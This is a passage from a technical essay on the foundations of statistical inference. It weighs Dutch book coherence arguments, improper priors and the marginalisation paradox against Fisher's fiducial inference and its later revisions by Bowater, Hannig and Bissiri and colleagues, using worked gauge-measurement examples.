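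The laboratory that may drop Bayes' analogy after seeing the reading is in a worse position. Before the measurement, it uses its N(0, 4) prior to price a ticket on "between 1 and 3 microns, if the gauge reads 2.576" at 0.74. After that reading, it will quote 0.74 if it keeps the analogy or 0.61 if it drops it. A gambler can sell it the ticket at 0.74 and buy it back at the new quote, either breaking even or gaining 0.13. The laboratory is not certain to lose, but if it knows it might drop the analogy, it has good reason not to trade at 0.74.

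Lewis's argument also assumes that evidence arrives as a statement learned with certainty, and that the agent had listed all such statements beforehand. A reading from a digital gauge comes close to this, but other evidence fits less well. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that when people learn that something is true, they sometimes also change their views about *what makes* it true. Conditionalisation does not allow for this, since it leaves all probabilities given E unchanged.

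### Posting odds after seeing the data

So far the agent had a prior, but the statistical theorems apply to someone who claims to have none. David Freedman and Roger Purves proved the first of them in 1969. In their game, a master of ceremonies picks a value of the parameter, draws data from the model for that value, and shows the data to a bookmaker and a gambler. The bookmaker posts odds on the parameter, the gambler bets, and the master of ceremonies reveals the true value. Freedman and Purves assumed that the parameter and the data can each take only finitely many values, and showed that unless the bookmaker's odds are the posteriors from some prior, the gambler has a system with positive expected winnings for every value of the parameter.

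For example, a part is either good or bad, and a test classifies it correctly 80% of the time whichever it is. A cautious inspector with no prior always reports a 70% probability that the test is right. A gambler repeatedly buys a ticket that costs 0.70 and pays 1 if the test is right. For either kind of part, the gambler gains 0.30 with probability 0.8 and loses 0.70 with probability 0.2, for an average gain of 0.10 per ticket. No prior gives the inspector's probabilities. Under Bayes' theorem, the odds that the part is good should be 16 times higher after a "good" verdict than after a "bad" one, but the inspector's odds are only about 5.4 times higher.

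The inspector does not lose every bet, though. In *Dutch book against some 'objective' priors*, Eaton and Freedman stress that de Finetti's theorem is about actual loss and this one is about expected loss. Some people see that change as a small variation, they note, and others see it as major and subversive. The expected loss is an average over all the data that might have appeared for a fixed value of the parameter, and strict Bayesians normally refuse to judge an inference by such an average. In *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*, Lindley (1990) argues that the sample space, which Jeffreys described as the observations that might have been obtained but weren't, is irrelevant once the data are in.

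A Bayesian can still apply the theorem without contradiction before seeing the data. If the gambler's system has a positive expectation for every value of the parameter, the inspector should expect to lose to it, whatever the inspector believes about the part. The inspector's reporting rule therefore looks bad in advance. This is a valid criticism of the rule, which covers every possible result, but again not of the one number the inspector reports today.

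Most statistical models have infinitely many parameter values, and extending the theorem to these models changes what counts as a prior. Ordinary probability is *countably additive*, meaning that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. De Finetti required this only for finitely many events. A *finitely additive* prior can spread a total probability of one evenly over the whole line, so that every interval of length one has probability zero. Countable additivity rules this out, because the line can be divided into a sequence of such intervals, and their probabilities would add up to zero instead of one.

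In *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility* (1976; journal version 1978), Heath and Sudderth proved that a rule for assigning probabilities after seeing data is coherent exactly when it is the posterior of some finitely additive prior. Coherent here means that no finite combination of bets gives the gambler an expected gain that stays above some fixed positive amount for every parameter value. They also found such a prior for every model in which the parameter only shifts the distribution of the data. For a normally distributed reading, the resulting posterior is the familiar one centred on the reading.

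So the fiducial answer for the gauge, N(2.576, 1), is coherent. A fiducial statistician who reports N(x, 1) for every reading x cannot lose to a Dutch book in this sense, even without considering Bayes' theorem. A Bayesian can point out that some prior would have given the same answers, but that prior gives probability one to the excess being more than a mile in one direction or the other, which nobody in the laboratory believes.

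Finitely additive priors also cause problems for conditionalisation. Heath and Sudderth note that some of these priors have no posterior. Howson (2014), in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation*, accepts de Finetti's reasons for rejecting countable additivity and concludes that we must therefore give up conditionalisation as a general rule.

*Fully Coherent Inference* (Brunk, 1991) allows improper priors instead. If an inference comes from such a prior, and the two meet a compatibility condition, then a gambler whose expected payoff is never negative must have an expected payoff of zero, except perhaps for parameter values to which the prior gives no weight. This excludes the guaranteed gains that Heath and Sudderth exclude, and also bets that the gambler expects to win for some parameter values and never expects to lose. Conversely, if the model and the inference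 vary continuously, a weaker form of coherence implies that the inference comes from a posterior.

### Default priors that lose money

The same standard catches some people who do use Bayes' theorem. Heath and Sudderth give an example that takes only a few lines. A crude instrument gives a reading x that is equally likely to be anywhere between half and one and a half times the true value θ. Someone who knows nothing about θ except that it is positive uses a flat prior. The likelihood is 1/θ for values of θ between 2x/3 and 2x, so the posterior probability that θ is no larger than the reading is

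log(3/2) / log 3 = 0.369.

But whatever θ is, half of all readings are at least as large as θ. A gambler who always buys a ticket on "θ is no larger than the reading" for 0.369 wins half the time and gains an average of 0.131 per ticket.

The flat prior also gives worse estimates than necessary here. Suppose the penalty for an estimate is its error as a fraction of the estimate. Under the flat prior, the best estimate is then 1.33 times the reading, which has an average penalty of 0.284. Multiplying the reading by 1.155 instead lowers the average penalty to 0.268. Both averages are the same whatever the true value is.

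A different improper prior avoids the problem. It gives θ a weight of 1/θ, which treats all scales of measurement alike, and the posterior probability is then exactly one half. But Eaton and Freedman show that choosing a default prior to suit the symmetry of the problem is not always enough. In their example, several quantities are observed repeatedly and follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and an unknown *covariance matrix*, which records how much each quantity varies and how each pair varies together. Jeffreys' prior for this matrix respects all the symmetries of the problem, and many Bayesians have used it.

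Suppose a statistician has three past observations of two quantities, such as a part's errors in length and width, and has to predict whether the next length error will be smaller in size than the square root of the sum of the three past squared length errors. Under the model, this happens 82% of the time, whatever the covariance matrix. Bayes' theorem with Jeffreys' prior gives it a probability of 71%, whatever the three observations were. Before seeing the data, the statistician should therefore pay 0.82 for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and after seeing the data will always sell it for 0.71. With only one quantity, the two probabilities are equal and this problem does not arise.

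Anyone who uses Dutch books to rule out fiducial and confidence methods must therefore also give up some respectable Bayesian methods. Eaton and Freedman doubt how much this matters in practice, since few statisticians place bets when they analyse data and few bookmakers follow de Finetti's rules. I would not dismiss the 71% for those reasons.

 A forecast of 71% for something that happens 82% of the time is a bad forecast, whether or not anyone bets on it.

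### Two answers to one question

With an improper prior, two ways of calculating the same posterior can also give different results, even though both use Bayes' theorem. One calculation uses all the data, and the other uses only a part that seems to contain everything relevant. Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek published a full analysis of this *marginalisation paradox* in 1973.

Suppose two lamps burn out at random, each with a constant failure rate. The second lamp has either the same failure rate as the first or twice that rate, and the two possibilities start out equally probable. Nobody knows the first lamp's rate, so a statistician gives it a flat prior. She uses both lifetimes, applies Bayes' theorem and sums out the unknown rate. Her odds on "same rate" turn out to depend only on r, the second lifetime divided by the first:

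(1 + 2r)³ / 2(1 + r)³.

A colleague hears this and asks to see only r. The distribution of r does not involve the first lamp's rate at all, so he needs no prior for it. His odds are

(1 + 2r)² / 2(1 + r)².

| Ratio r | Her probability of "same rate" | His probability of "same rate" | Prior he would need to agree with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The last column changes with the data, so no prior of his could reproduce her answers. Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes’ Law*, notes that this mismatch cannot happen with proper priors. In the lamp example, it also disappears if she replaces the flat prior with one proportional to 1/rate.

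The physicist Edwin Jaynes, who wanted a unique prior for each state of information, disputed the paradox for years. He argued that the two statisticians had different prior information, and that a careful calculation would treat an improper prior as the limit of a sequence of proper ones. Wallstrom points out that Dawid, Stone and Zidek agreed about taking limits, and attributes the whole dispute to the kind of limit used. Jaynes held the data fixed while the priors widened. Stone asked whether the limiting answer is close to the proper one for the data one would expect under the proper prior.

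Stone gives an example in which the posterior from an improper prior disagrees with the posterior from a proper prior that approximates it. Suppose a reading x is N(θ, 1) and the prior weight grows as exp(θ), which is improper. The usual formula gives the posterior N(x + 1, 1). A normal prior with mean 10,000 and variance 10,000 is proper and approximates this one near zero. For readings near zero, its posterior is also centred close to x + 1, but anyone who holds this prior expects a reading of about 10,000 and almost never one near zero. At a reading of exactly 10,000, its posterior is centred on 10,000, while the improper prior's is centred on 10,001.

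Stone's kind of limit removes the marginalisation paradox. For simple shifts and changes of scale, the limit exists and agrees with the usual formula, which is why the flat prior causes no trouble with the gauge. In more complicated problems, such as the one with the covariance matrix, the limit for the usual "ignorance" priors does not seem to exist. Wallstrom therefore thinks the paradox is still a serious challenge to the kind of objective Bayesianism that Jaynes defended.

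### Arguments that do not mention betting

Savage's axioms lead to a similar conclusion without bookmakers. They concern preferences between acts whose results depend on unknown facts. A person must be able to rank any two acts, and the ranking must not be circular. If two acts have the same result whenever E is false, the choice between them must not depend on what that result is. Savage proved that a person who satisfies these and a few more technical axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single probability distribution. Such a person ranks acts that differ only when E is true by their expected utility under the conditional probabilities given E.

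Ranking everything is a strong demand. Many people would rather bet on red from an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than from an urn with unknown proportions of each, and they would also rather bet on blue from the first urn. No single probability for red in the second urn fits both preferences. Savage would call this a mistake, but others would call it a sensible response to not knowing what is in the urn. The axioms also describe preferences at one time, so Hacking's objection applies here. In a later edition of *Foundations of Statistics*, the book that contains the axioms, Savage (1972) calls some of its claims for personal probability in statistics "evidently controversial".

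The physicist Richard Cox, not to be confused with David Cox, started in 1946 from the idea that plausibility comes in degrees and that each degree is a real number. Suppose the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B, through some function F. Three statements can then be combined in two orders, and the results must agree:

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

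With some smoothness assumptions, the only solutions become ordinary multiplication after a change of scale, which gives the product rule of probability. A similar argument about "A" and "not A" gives the addition rule. Jaynes based a theory of scientific reasoning on this. Anyone who thinks that ignorance needs a range of numbers, or a number with a grade of strength attached, will reject the first step. A rule for updating also requires the assumption that a person who learns B should now reason exactly as they previously reasoned when supposing B.

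Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, appeal to accuracy. They prove that under certain conditions conditionalisation is the only updating rule that maximises expected *epistemic utility*, a score for how good one's beliefs are given the facts. With a common score, the penalty is the squared distance between one's probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Lewis's agent, who gives H a probability of 0.6 given E, can work out the expected penalty for each plan:

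- holding 0.6 after learning E: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24
- holding 0.4 after learning E: 0.6 × 0.6² + 0.4 × 0.4² = 0.28

The agent expects the plan to hold 0.4 to score worse. This result depends on how the score is defined. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, the best plan would be to hold a probability of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* therefore assumes a score under which every probability distribution has the best expected score when the expectation is calculated from that distribution. The agent's expectation also uses its old probabilities. That is reasonable while the agent still trusts them, but people stop trusting theirs in cases like the surprising reading of 9 microns.

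Lindley adds an argument about whether separate analyses fit together. Suppose a part is either exactly on standard or exactly 4 microns over, and a coin decides whether the laboratory uses a fine gauge with a standard error of 1 micron or a coarse one with a standard error of 4. Many laboratories would allow a 5% false alarm rate with either gauge. They would then miss about 1% of faulty parts with the fine gauge and 74% with the coarse one. They could miss fewer faulty parts overall, with about the same overall false alarm rate, by allowing 1.4% false alarms with the fine gauge and 8.5% with the coarse one.

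| Policy | Average false alarm rate | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms with either gauge | 5.0% | 37% |
| 1.4% with the fine gauge, 8.5% with the coarse | 5.0% | 34% |

To avoid such waste in general, the laboratory has to trade false alarms against misses at the same rate for both gauges. Lindley interprets that rate as prior odds. This is a good argument against a fixed 5% level, but a weaker argument that everyone needs a prior, because the rate also reflects how serious each mistake is, and a laboratory could set it on that basis alone. A frequentist can also reply that the coarse gauge's error rates no longer matter once the coin toss has selected the fine one.

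Lindley regards the agreement between the various axiom systems as a sign that probability is inevitable, and writes, "I know of no axiom system that leads to confidence measures." Lindley knows of axioms that lead to upper and lower probabilities, but considers them defective because they do not always recommend a single action. This objection assumes that there is always a single right action to recommend, which a cautious person disputes.

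Bowater replies that accepting the axioms for every situation takes as much intuition as accepting Bayes' theorem directly. This is partly right, because a set of axioms taken together cannot be more probable than a conclusion it implies. But a proof can still change minds. Someone may find each of Savage's axioms obvious without having seen what they imply together, and must then reject one of them or accept the result. Bowater could strengthen the reply by naming the axiom to reject. The best candidate is the requirement to have a definite preference, or a definite price, for everything.

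### Whom the theorems bind

The theorems apply most strongly to a person who has a full prior, will buy or sell bets at the prices it implies, and decides in advance how to respond to each possible result. For that person, any plan other than conditionalisation is a mistake by their own standards. A laboratory with good records of 500 similar parts is close to this position, and it would need a good reason to plan to adopt any distribution other than N(2.06, 0.8) after a reading of 2.576.

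If people without a prior offer their post-data distributions as betting odds for every possible result, those odds must still match some prior, if only a finitely additive one. The fiducial distribution for the gauge does match one. If a fiducial rule matches no such prior, a gambler can expect to profit from it whatever the parameter is. A fiducial statistician could answer that the probabilities were never meant as odds, but Bowater can't easily say this, because someone who finds an event very similar to a draw from Bowater's urn should be nearly as willing to bet on one as on the other. Bowater has a natural reason to refuse the bet only when the analogy is weak.

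Bayes' theorem hardly constrains someone who reports a distribution for one reading and commits to nothing about other readings, because almost any single distribution is the posterior from some weight function, as the reverse calculation shows.

Coherence also doesn't make a distribution sensible. A laboratory could start from the prior N(50, 0.01), see a reading of 2.576 and report that the part is about 49.5 microns over the standard. No gambler could make a Dutch book against the laboratory, but its customer would be right to use a different one.

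## Fiducial inference: carrying a known error distribution over to the parameter

The laboratory's gauge adds a random error e to the true excess μ, so the reading is

x = μ + e, with e ~ N(0, 1).

The gauge then reads 2.576. The error e now has a definite value, but it is unknown because μ is unknown. The fiducial argument still uses N(0, 1) for the error, so μ = 2.576 − e follows N(2.576, 1). For μ to lie between 1 and 3 microns, e must lie between −0.424 and 1.576. The probability of this was 0.61 before the measurement, so the fiducial probability the customer asked for is also 0.61.

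The quantity x − μ is a *pivot*, a function of the data and the parameter that has the same distribution whatever the parameter's value. For the crude instrument of the previous section, the pivot is x/θ, which is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. If the statistician still treats x/θ as uniform after seeing the reading, the probability that θ is no larger than the reading is one half. The fiducial argument gives this fair figure without requiring a choice of weight function, whereas a flat prior gave 0.369, and bets based on it lost money to a gambler.

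Buehler (1979), in *Fiducial Inference*, compares μ to a coin that has already landed. The outcome is fixed, but we still give heads a probability of one half until we look. Buehler uses this comparison to answer some people's objection that μ cannot have a distribution because it is a fixed number.

### Fisher's general formula

Fisher's 1930 version needs only the distribution of a single statistic x. Let F(x; θ) be the probability that the statistic comes out at x or less when the parameter is θ. The fiducial distribution is then

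P(parameter ≤ θ) = 1 − F(x; θ),

with density −∂F/∂θ. Dawid gives conditions under which this works:

- x and θ each range over an open interval;
- F is continuous in both;
- for any fixed θ, F rises strictly from 0 to 1 as x increases;
- for any fixed x, F falls strictly from 1 to 0 as θ increases.

(If F rises with θ instead, F itself is the fiducial distribution function.) Under these conditions F(x; θ) is a pivot, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the gauge, a reading of 2.576 or more has probability 0.005 when μ is zero, and the formula gives the same probability that μ is zero or less. The formula turns a one-sided P value into a probability about the parameter, which is usually considered a beginner's mistake.

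In Fisher's own example, described in Fraser's encyclopaedia entry *fiducial inference*, four pairs of observations had a sample correlation of 0.99. If the true correlation were 0.765, a sample correlation below 0.99 would occur 95% of the time. Fisher therefore assigned a 95% fiducial probability to the true correlation being above 0.765.

Counts break the conditions because F then changes in jumps. When three of ten patients recover on a new drug, the formula gives a probability of 0.83 that the cure rate is below one half. If the statistician instead counts the seven who did not recover, the formula gives 0.95 for the same claim. Known limits on the parameter also break the conditions. In the earlier example, where the reading was 4.5 microns and the upper limit was 5, the possible values of μ get a total probability of 0.69 instead of 1.

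Fisher also wanted the statistic to be *sufficient*, meaning that it keeps all the information in the data about the parameter. Without this rule, a laboratory with 100 readings could average only the first 50 and get a fiducial distribution with twice the variance.

### Whether the reading is evidence about the error

The fiducial argument depends on the error having the same distribution after we see the reading as it had before. Fisher set two vague conditions for this. There must be no prior information about the parameter, and the data must be uninformative about the pivot, which here is the error.

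Prior knowledge about the true excess invalidates this step. Suppose the part came from the bin in which the true excesses follow N(0, 4). Among parts that read 2.576, the error then follows N(0.52, 0.8) and is positive 72% of the time. The bin holds more parts with true excesses a little below 2.576 than a little above it, so a reading of 2.576 more often comes from a smaller excess and a positive error. For anyone who knows about the bin, the reading therefore gives information about the error, and N(0, 1) is no longer the right distribution for it.

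Buehler offers a frequency argument for the step, based on many measurements of parts with arbitrary true values. The true values, each plotted relative to its own reading, form a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the present μ looks like a random draw from such a curve centred on 2.576. But this curve pools measurements with different readings. In the bin example, the errors follow N(0, 1) over all the parts but N(0.52, 0.8) among those that read 2.576. The argument needs some reason to treat this reading as typical of the whole collection.

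The philosopher Ian Hacking tried to state the missing condition exactly. In Dawid's account, Hacking's *principle of irrelevance* requires the likelihood, written as a function of the pivot, to have the same shape for every possible data set. For the gauge, the likelihood exp{−(x − μ)²/2} becomes exp{−e²/2} whatever the reading, so the condition holds. Hacking proved that with one parameter and one statistic it holds only in a *location model*, where the parameter just shifts the distribution of the data, or in a model that becomes one after relabelling. The crude instrument qualifies because θ shifts the reading on a logarithmic scale.

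Bowater justifies the step by analogy. Suppose someone draws a ball, without looking, from an urn with seven red balls and three blue ones and hands it to an assistant, who looks at it, hides it under a cup and perhaps smiles. If the person who drew the ball has no idea whether a smile suggests red or blue, the probability of red can stay at 0.7. The hidden ball corresponds to the error and the smile to the reading. The analogy works well when the laboratory knew almost nothing about μ, but poorly when it had a firm opinion. Bowater describes the ideal case as one where μ might as well come from a population of completely unknown composition.

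A Bayesian can object that if every population is possible, the reading could mean almost anything about the error. If all the parts in the population were exactly on standard, for example, the error would certainly be 2.576. The ignorance Bowater describes explains why the laboratory can't calculate a new distribution for the error, but it doesn't show that N(0, 1) is still correct. In probability theory, every reading is irrelevant to the error only if all values of μ have equal weight beforehand. Someone who refuses to assign weights to μ has to judge separately that the reading is irrelevant, and many people would find that judgement natural for a gauge measuring an unfamiliar part.

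### Adding some knowledge of the parameter

Bowater (2019), in *Organic fiducial inference*, extends the method to people who do know something. The word "organic" signals that the theory is for living subjects and not for robots. Bowater distinguishes three arguments:

- The *strong* argument keeps the error's distribution unchanged.
- The *moderate* argument applies when the data rule out some values of the error. It removes those values and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.
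- The *weak* argument multiplies the error's density by a weight function of the parameter, which the person must choose before seeing the data.

With a reading of 4.5 and an upper limit of 5 on μ, the error cannot be below −0.5. The moderate argument cuts off the normal curve below that point and rescales the rest, which raises the probability that μ is between 4 and 5 from 0.38 to 0.55. Bowater concedes that this is less attractive than the strong argument, because the data now change one's beliefs about the error. He compares it to the widely accepted practice of rescaling a distribution after learning that some values are impossible.

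Dawid doubts that the rescaling is justified in a model of this kind. To condition properly on a piece of information, one has to know what other information one might have received instead, and the alternatives must not overlap. Here they overlap, because a reading of 4.5 rules out errors below −0.5 and a reading of 4 rules out errors below −1. Before the measurement, the error is positive with probability one half. Whatever the reading, the moderate argument then cuts off some or all of the negative errors, so the probability of a positive error always rises (to 0.72 for a reading of 4.5). The laboratory knows in advance which way its opinion will move, so it could just as well have changed its opinion before measuring. With a prior that is flat below 5 and zero above, Bayes' theorem gives the same distribution and so has the same problem.

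To illustrate the weak argument, suppose the gauge reads 0.5 and the person gives positive values of μ twice the weight of negative ones. This weighting raises the fiducial probability that μ is positive from 0.69 to 0.82. Bowater insists that the weight function is fundamentally different from a prior. The difference is hard to see in this example because the fiducial density is proportional to the likelihood, so weighting it gives the same result as Bayes' theorem with the weight function as the prior. The two methods differ only where the fiducial density is not proportional to the likelihood.

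### Lindley's theorem

Lindley's 1958 theorem, mentioned earlier, settles where that happens. A fiducial distribution is a posterior from some prior if and only if one can relabel the data and the parameter so as to get a location model. Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2015), in *Fiducial and Posterior Sampling*, give the heart of the proof in a few lines. Suppose the fiducial density equals the posterior from a prior h(θ), and let g(x) be the overall density of the data under that prior. Since the likelihood is ∂F/∂x, Bayes' theorem requires

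−∂F/∂θ = (∂F/∂x) h(θ) / g(x).

Every solution has the form F = S(G(x) − H(θ)), where G and H are the integrals of g and h. F therefore depends only on the difference between a transformed observation and a transformed parameter, which makes the model a location model. The prior is flat in H(θ) over the whole line, so it is always improper.

Fisher's first example, the correlation coefficient, falls outside this class. Taraldsen and Lindqvist cite a proof that no prior on the correlation gives Fisher's fiducial distribution as a posterior.

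Lindley's other result compares two ways to combine two data sets. One is to find the fiducial distribution from the first set, use it as the prior for the second, and apply Bayes' theorem. The other is to find the fiducial distribution from all the data at once. Lindley proved that, when a single sufficient statistic exists, the two methods give the same distribution only if the model reduces to a location model.

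Buehler quotes the density that Lindley used as an illustration. Read it as a model for waiting times x, with larger θ meaning shorter waits:

f(x; θ) = θ²(1 + x)e^(−θx) / (1 + θ), for x > 0.

Here F rises with θ, so the fiducial density is ∂F/∂θ. Dividing it by the likelihood gives the implied prior, which is proportional to

(1/θ) × [1 + 1/((1 + x)(1 + θ))].

The observation x appears in the formula, so the implied prior changes with the data. After a wait of 0.1, the bracket falls from 1.91 for θ near zero to 1 for very large θ. After a wait of 3.9, it falls only from 1.20 to 1.

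Now suppose that both waits occur, 0.1 and 3.9. Their sum, 4, is sufficient.

| Route | Probability that θ is above 1 |
|---|---|
| Fiducial distribution from 0.1, then Bayes' theorem with 3.9 | 23.7% |
| Fiducial distribution from 3.9, then Bayes' theorem with 0.1 | 25.3% |
| Fiducial distribution from the sum | 25.0% |

The differences would hardly matter in practice, but two observations should support the same conclusion whichever came first, as they always do in ordinary Bayesian updating from a fixed prior.

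### Which method to give up

Lindley concluded that the fiducial argument is inconsistent outside location models. His conclusion assumes that a distribution expressing what someone knows today can serve as the prior for tomorrow's data, and that Bayes' theorem is then the correct way to update it. This was a fair assumption to test Fisher on, since Buehler notes that one might infer from Fisher's own 1956 book that a fiducial distribution can act as a prior. Someone who never combines the fiducial argument with Bayes' theorem avoids the contradiction, because the fiducial distribution from the sum is the same in either order. But they must return to the original data each time, and they cannot update a fiducial distribution whose data are lost.

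Bowater instead treats the result as a counter-example to Bayes' theorem. This assumes that the fiducial distribution described very well what one knew after the first data set. Hacking's condition is a reason to question that assumption. In the waiting-time model, the likelihood favours a pivot value of 0.5 over one of 0.9 by about 1.5 to 1 after a very short wait, and by about 1.7 to 1 after a very long one. The data therefore give slight information about the pivot, which the fiducial argument leaves out.

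The best independent evidence for the fiducial answer is its frequency behaviour. When θ is exactly 1, the sum of two waits exceeds 4 in 25.0% of cases, and neither mixed route reproduces that figure. But Bowater rejects long-run performance as a test and so can rely only on the analogy. Of the two presuppositions, Lindley's is easier to defend, because it requires only that a distribution presented as knowledge be usable as knowledge. It is still an argument against treating fiducial probabilities as usable for every purpose, but it does not rule out all uses of them.

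Fraser finds Lindley's point "rather hollow" for a different reason. Critics complained that fiducial distributions depend on the choice of pivot, and that they give poor results when one sums out some parameters or restricts their range. Fraser replies that posteriors from default priors have the same faults, so it matters little that a fiducial distribution isn't such a posterior. That is a fair reply to objective Bayesians, but it doesn't answer someone with a genuine proper prior.

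### Several parameters

Suppose the laboratory does not know its gauge's standard error σ either. It takes five readings, with an average x̄ of 2.576 and a sample standard deviation s of 2.24. There are now two pivots, (x̄ − μ)/σ and s/σ. Keeping their joint distribution and solving for both parameters gives

μ = x̄ − (s/√5) t,

where t follows Student's distribution with four degrees of freedom, a bell curve with fatter tails than the normal. The central 95% of this distribution runs from −0.20 to 5.35 microns. Bayes' theorem with a prior weight of 1/σ gives the same range, and so does the textbook confidence interval.

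Fraser found the general reason for the agreement. Adding a constant to every reading, or changing the units, alters μ and σ in a matching way, and exactly one combination of the two turns any pair of values into any other pair. Such changes can be combined and undone, so they form a *group*. Fraser proved that when a model has this structure, the fiducial distribution equals the posterior from one particular prior, the *right Haar measure*, which is usually improper. For the five readings, this prior is the weight 1/σ.

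One model can have more than one group. Suppose a laboratory measures the length and width errors of three parts, knows that both kinds of error average zero, and wants their covariance matrix. A standard fiducial construction deals with one dimension first and then with the other, given the first. James Mauldon pointed out in 1955 that reversing the order changes the answer. If the three observed pairs have a correlation of zero, the fiducial probability that the true variance of the width errors exceeds the sum of the three squared width errors is 20% when width comes first and 52% when length comes first. Brillinger (1962), in *Examples Bearing on the Definition of Fiducial Probability with a Bibliography*, shows that extra requirements proposed to prevent such conflicts do not guarantee a unique answer, and argues that a problem symmetrical in its parameters should have a symmetrical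 solution.

Fraser's remedy was the *structural model*, in which the statistician specifies the group and the error variable along with the distribution of the data. The 20% and the 52% then belong to different problems, each with a unique answer. But the two models assign the same probability to any given data set, so no amount of data could show which one is right. The statistician has to choose between them using knowledge of how the errors arise, which a laboratory often lacks.

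Dawid and Stone's *functional models* of 1982 drop the group and let the data be any known function of the parameter and an error. Dawid's review uses them to expose a further problem, which appears when someone learns a fact about the parameters after forming the fiducial distribution. Take a gauge with unknown σ that reads a part twice, at +0.707 and −0.707 microns, so that x̄ is 0 and s is 1. The laboratory then learns that μ/σ is zero, and wants the probability that σ is above 1 micron. It can proceed in two ways:

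- It can work out the joint fiducial distribution of μ/σ and σ and condition on μ/σ = 0, which gives 68%.
- It can assume μ/σ = 0 from the start and then ask what the readings show about the errors, which gives 39%.

Both routes use the fact that the average error was exactly zero. The first treats this as the value of the average error, which has no bearing on how spread out the errors were. The second treats it as the value of the ratio of the average error to the spread, and a ratio close to zero is more likely when the spread is large. A large spread among the errors is in turn evidence of a small σ. Both calculations are valid in probability theory, and the fiducial argument gives no reason to prefer one. The usual analysis gives the 39% when μ is known from the outset to be zero.

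Dawid concludes that fiducial inference is unambiguous and self-consistent only under very limited conditions. Wilkinson (1977), in *On Resolving the Controversy in Statistical Inference*, keeps every fiducial statement and accepts the inconsistencies. He argues that probabilities drawn from data are "inherently noncoherent", so in general no single distribution over the parameters can represent them.

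### Hannig's generalised fiducial inference

Jan Hannig, a statistician at the University of North Carolina, turned the fiducial idea into a recipe for almost any model. Hannig (2020), in *Short course on Generalized Fiducial Inference*, starts from a *data-generating equation* X = G(U, θ), where U is random with a known distribution. The recipe has four steps:

1. Draw a new value U* from that distribution.
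2. Find the θ for which G(U*, θ) comes closest to the observed data.
3. Keep this θ only if the distance is below a small tolerance.
4. Repeat many times, and let the tolerance shrink to zero.

The values of θ that survive form the generalised fiducial distribution. For continuous data its density is

r(θ | x) = f(x | θ) J(x, θ) / ∫ f(x | θ′) J(x, θ′) dθ′.

The factor J measures how fast the data would change with θ if U stayed fixed. With one parameter and one observation, it is the absolute value of the derivative of G with respect to θ. For the gauge, G = μ + U, so J = 1 and the result is again N(2.576, 1). For the crude instrument, G = θU, so J = U = x/θ, which acts as the prior weight 1/θ.

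J takes the place of the prior in Bayes' theorem, but it may depend on the data. With several observations, it also depends on how one measures distance in the second step. Euclidean distance gives the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives, while using the largest single discrepancy gives the sum of the derivatives' absolute values. For waits of 0.1 and 3.9, in either order, both choices give a probability of 25.3% that θ is above 1. Lindley's objection still applies because J changes with each new observation. Using Bayes' theorem to update the distribution from the first wait therefore does not give the distribution from both waits.

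Counts need an extra choice. For the drug trial, Hannig gives each patient a random number between 0 and 1, and the patient recovers if the number is no larger than the cure rate. With three recoveries out of ten, the cure rate must lie between the third and fourth smallest numbers. The lower end of this interval is below one half with probability 0.95 and the upper end with probability 0.83, which are the two conflicting answers from Fisher's formula. One way of picking a point inside the interval gives 0.90. (One can also report the whole interval, which leads to belief functions, and Bowater (2021), in *A revision to the theory of organic fiducial inference*, picks the point by a small Bayesian step.)

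Dawid calls such choices ad hoc. He sees no correct way to condition when the data rule out some errors and the alternatives overlap, and the choice of distance in Hannig's recipe settles the matter by convention. Hannig does not really dispute this. He describes his view as frequentist and defends the method with large-sample theorems and simulations, but leaves its philosophical interpretation open. He therefore does not need to claim that the data are uninformative about the error. But a customer who asks why the probability that the cure rate is below one half is 0.90 will be told that the method has a good record. Objective Bayesians defend their default priors in the same way.

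### A reappraisal in 2025

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2025), in *A New Look at Fiducial Inference*, think both versions lack a proper interpretation. They regard Fisher's distribution as a heuristic. In their view, Hannig gains generality by simply switching which quantity is random and which is fixed. They start instead from Joseph Doob's 1949 result that an infinite sample would reveal the parameter exactly. Uncertainty about the parameter is then uncertainty about the unseen observations.

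Their method simulates those observations. It draws a new reading from the model with the parameter set to the current estimate, updates the estimate, draws again, and continues indefinitely. The value on which the estimate settles is one draw from what they call the *Doob fiducial distribution*. For readings with a known standard deviation σ, the estimate T changes by

T_(m+1) = T_m + σZ_m / (m + 1),

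where m is the number of readings so far and the Z's are independent standard normal errors. Starting from n real readings, the result is a normal distribution centred on their average, with variance σ²(1/(n+1)² + 1/(n+2)² + …).

This method avoids the contested step because it makes no claim about the error that has already occurred. It relies on future errors following N(0, 1), which nobody disputes. But it also assumes that each future reading centres on the current estimate, which is false whenever the estimate differs from the true value.

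Bissiri and colleagues show that their variance is close to Fisher's σ²/n in large samples, but it is noticeably smaller in small ones. If 2.576 is the average of 100 observations with a standard deviation of 10, the method gives a variance of 0.995. If it is a single reading with a standard deviation of 1, the method gives 0.645, and the probability that μ is between 1 and 3 microns becomes 0.68 instead of 0.61. The two cases have the same likelihood, and Fisher's argument and Bayes' theorem each give the same distribution in both cases. Nothing about the part justifies the extra confidence in the second case. The central 95% range from a single reading would contain the true value only 88% of the time.

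A larger sample does not always fix this. In another of their examples, 50 observations are uniform between 0 and an unknown limit θ, and the largest is 0.947. Their bounds put the mean of the new distribution at no more than 0.957, compared with 0.966 for Fisher's. On average, the true limit is about 2% above the largest of 50 such observations, which matches Fisher's mean, but the new method's mean is at most about 1% above. As the sample grows, the gap between the limit and the largest observation shrinks together with the new method's underestimate of it, so the method still places the limit too close to the largest observation.

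## Confidence distributions: intervals at every level combined into one curve

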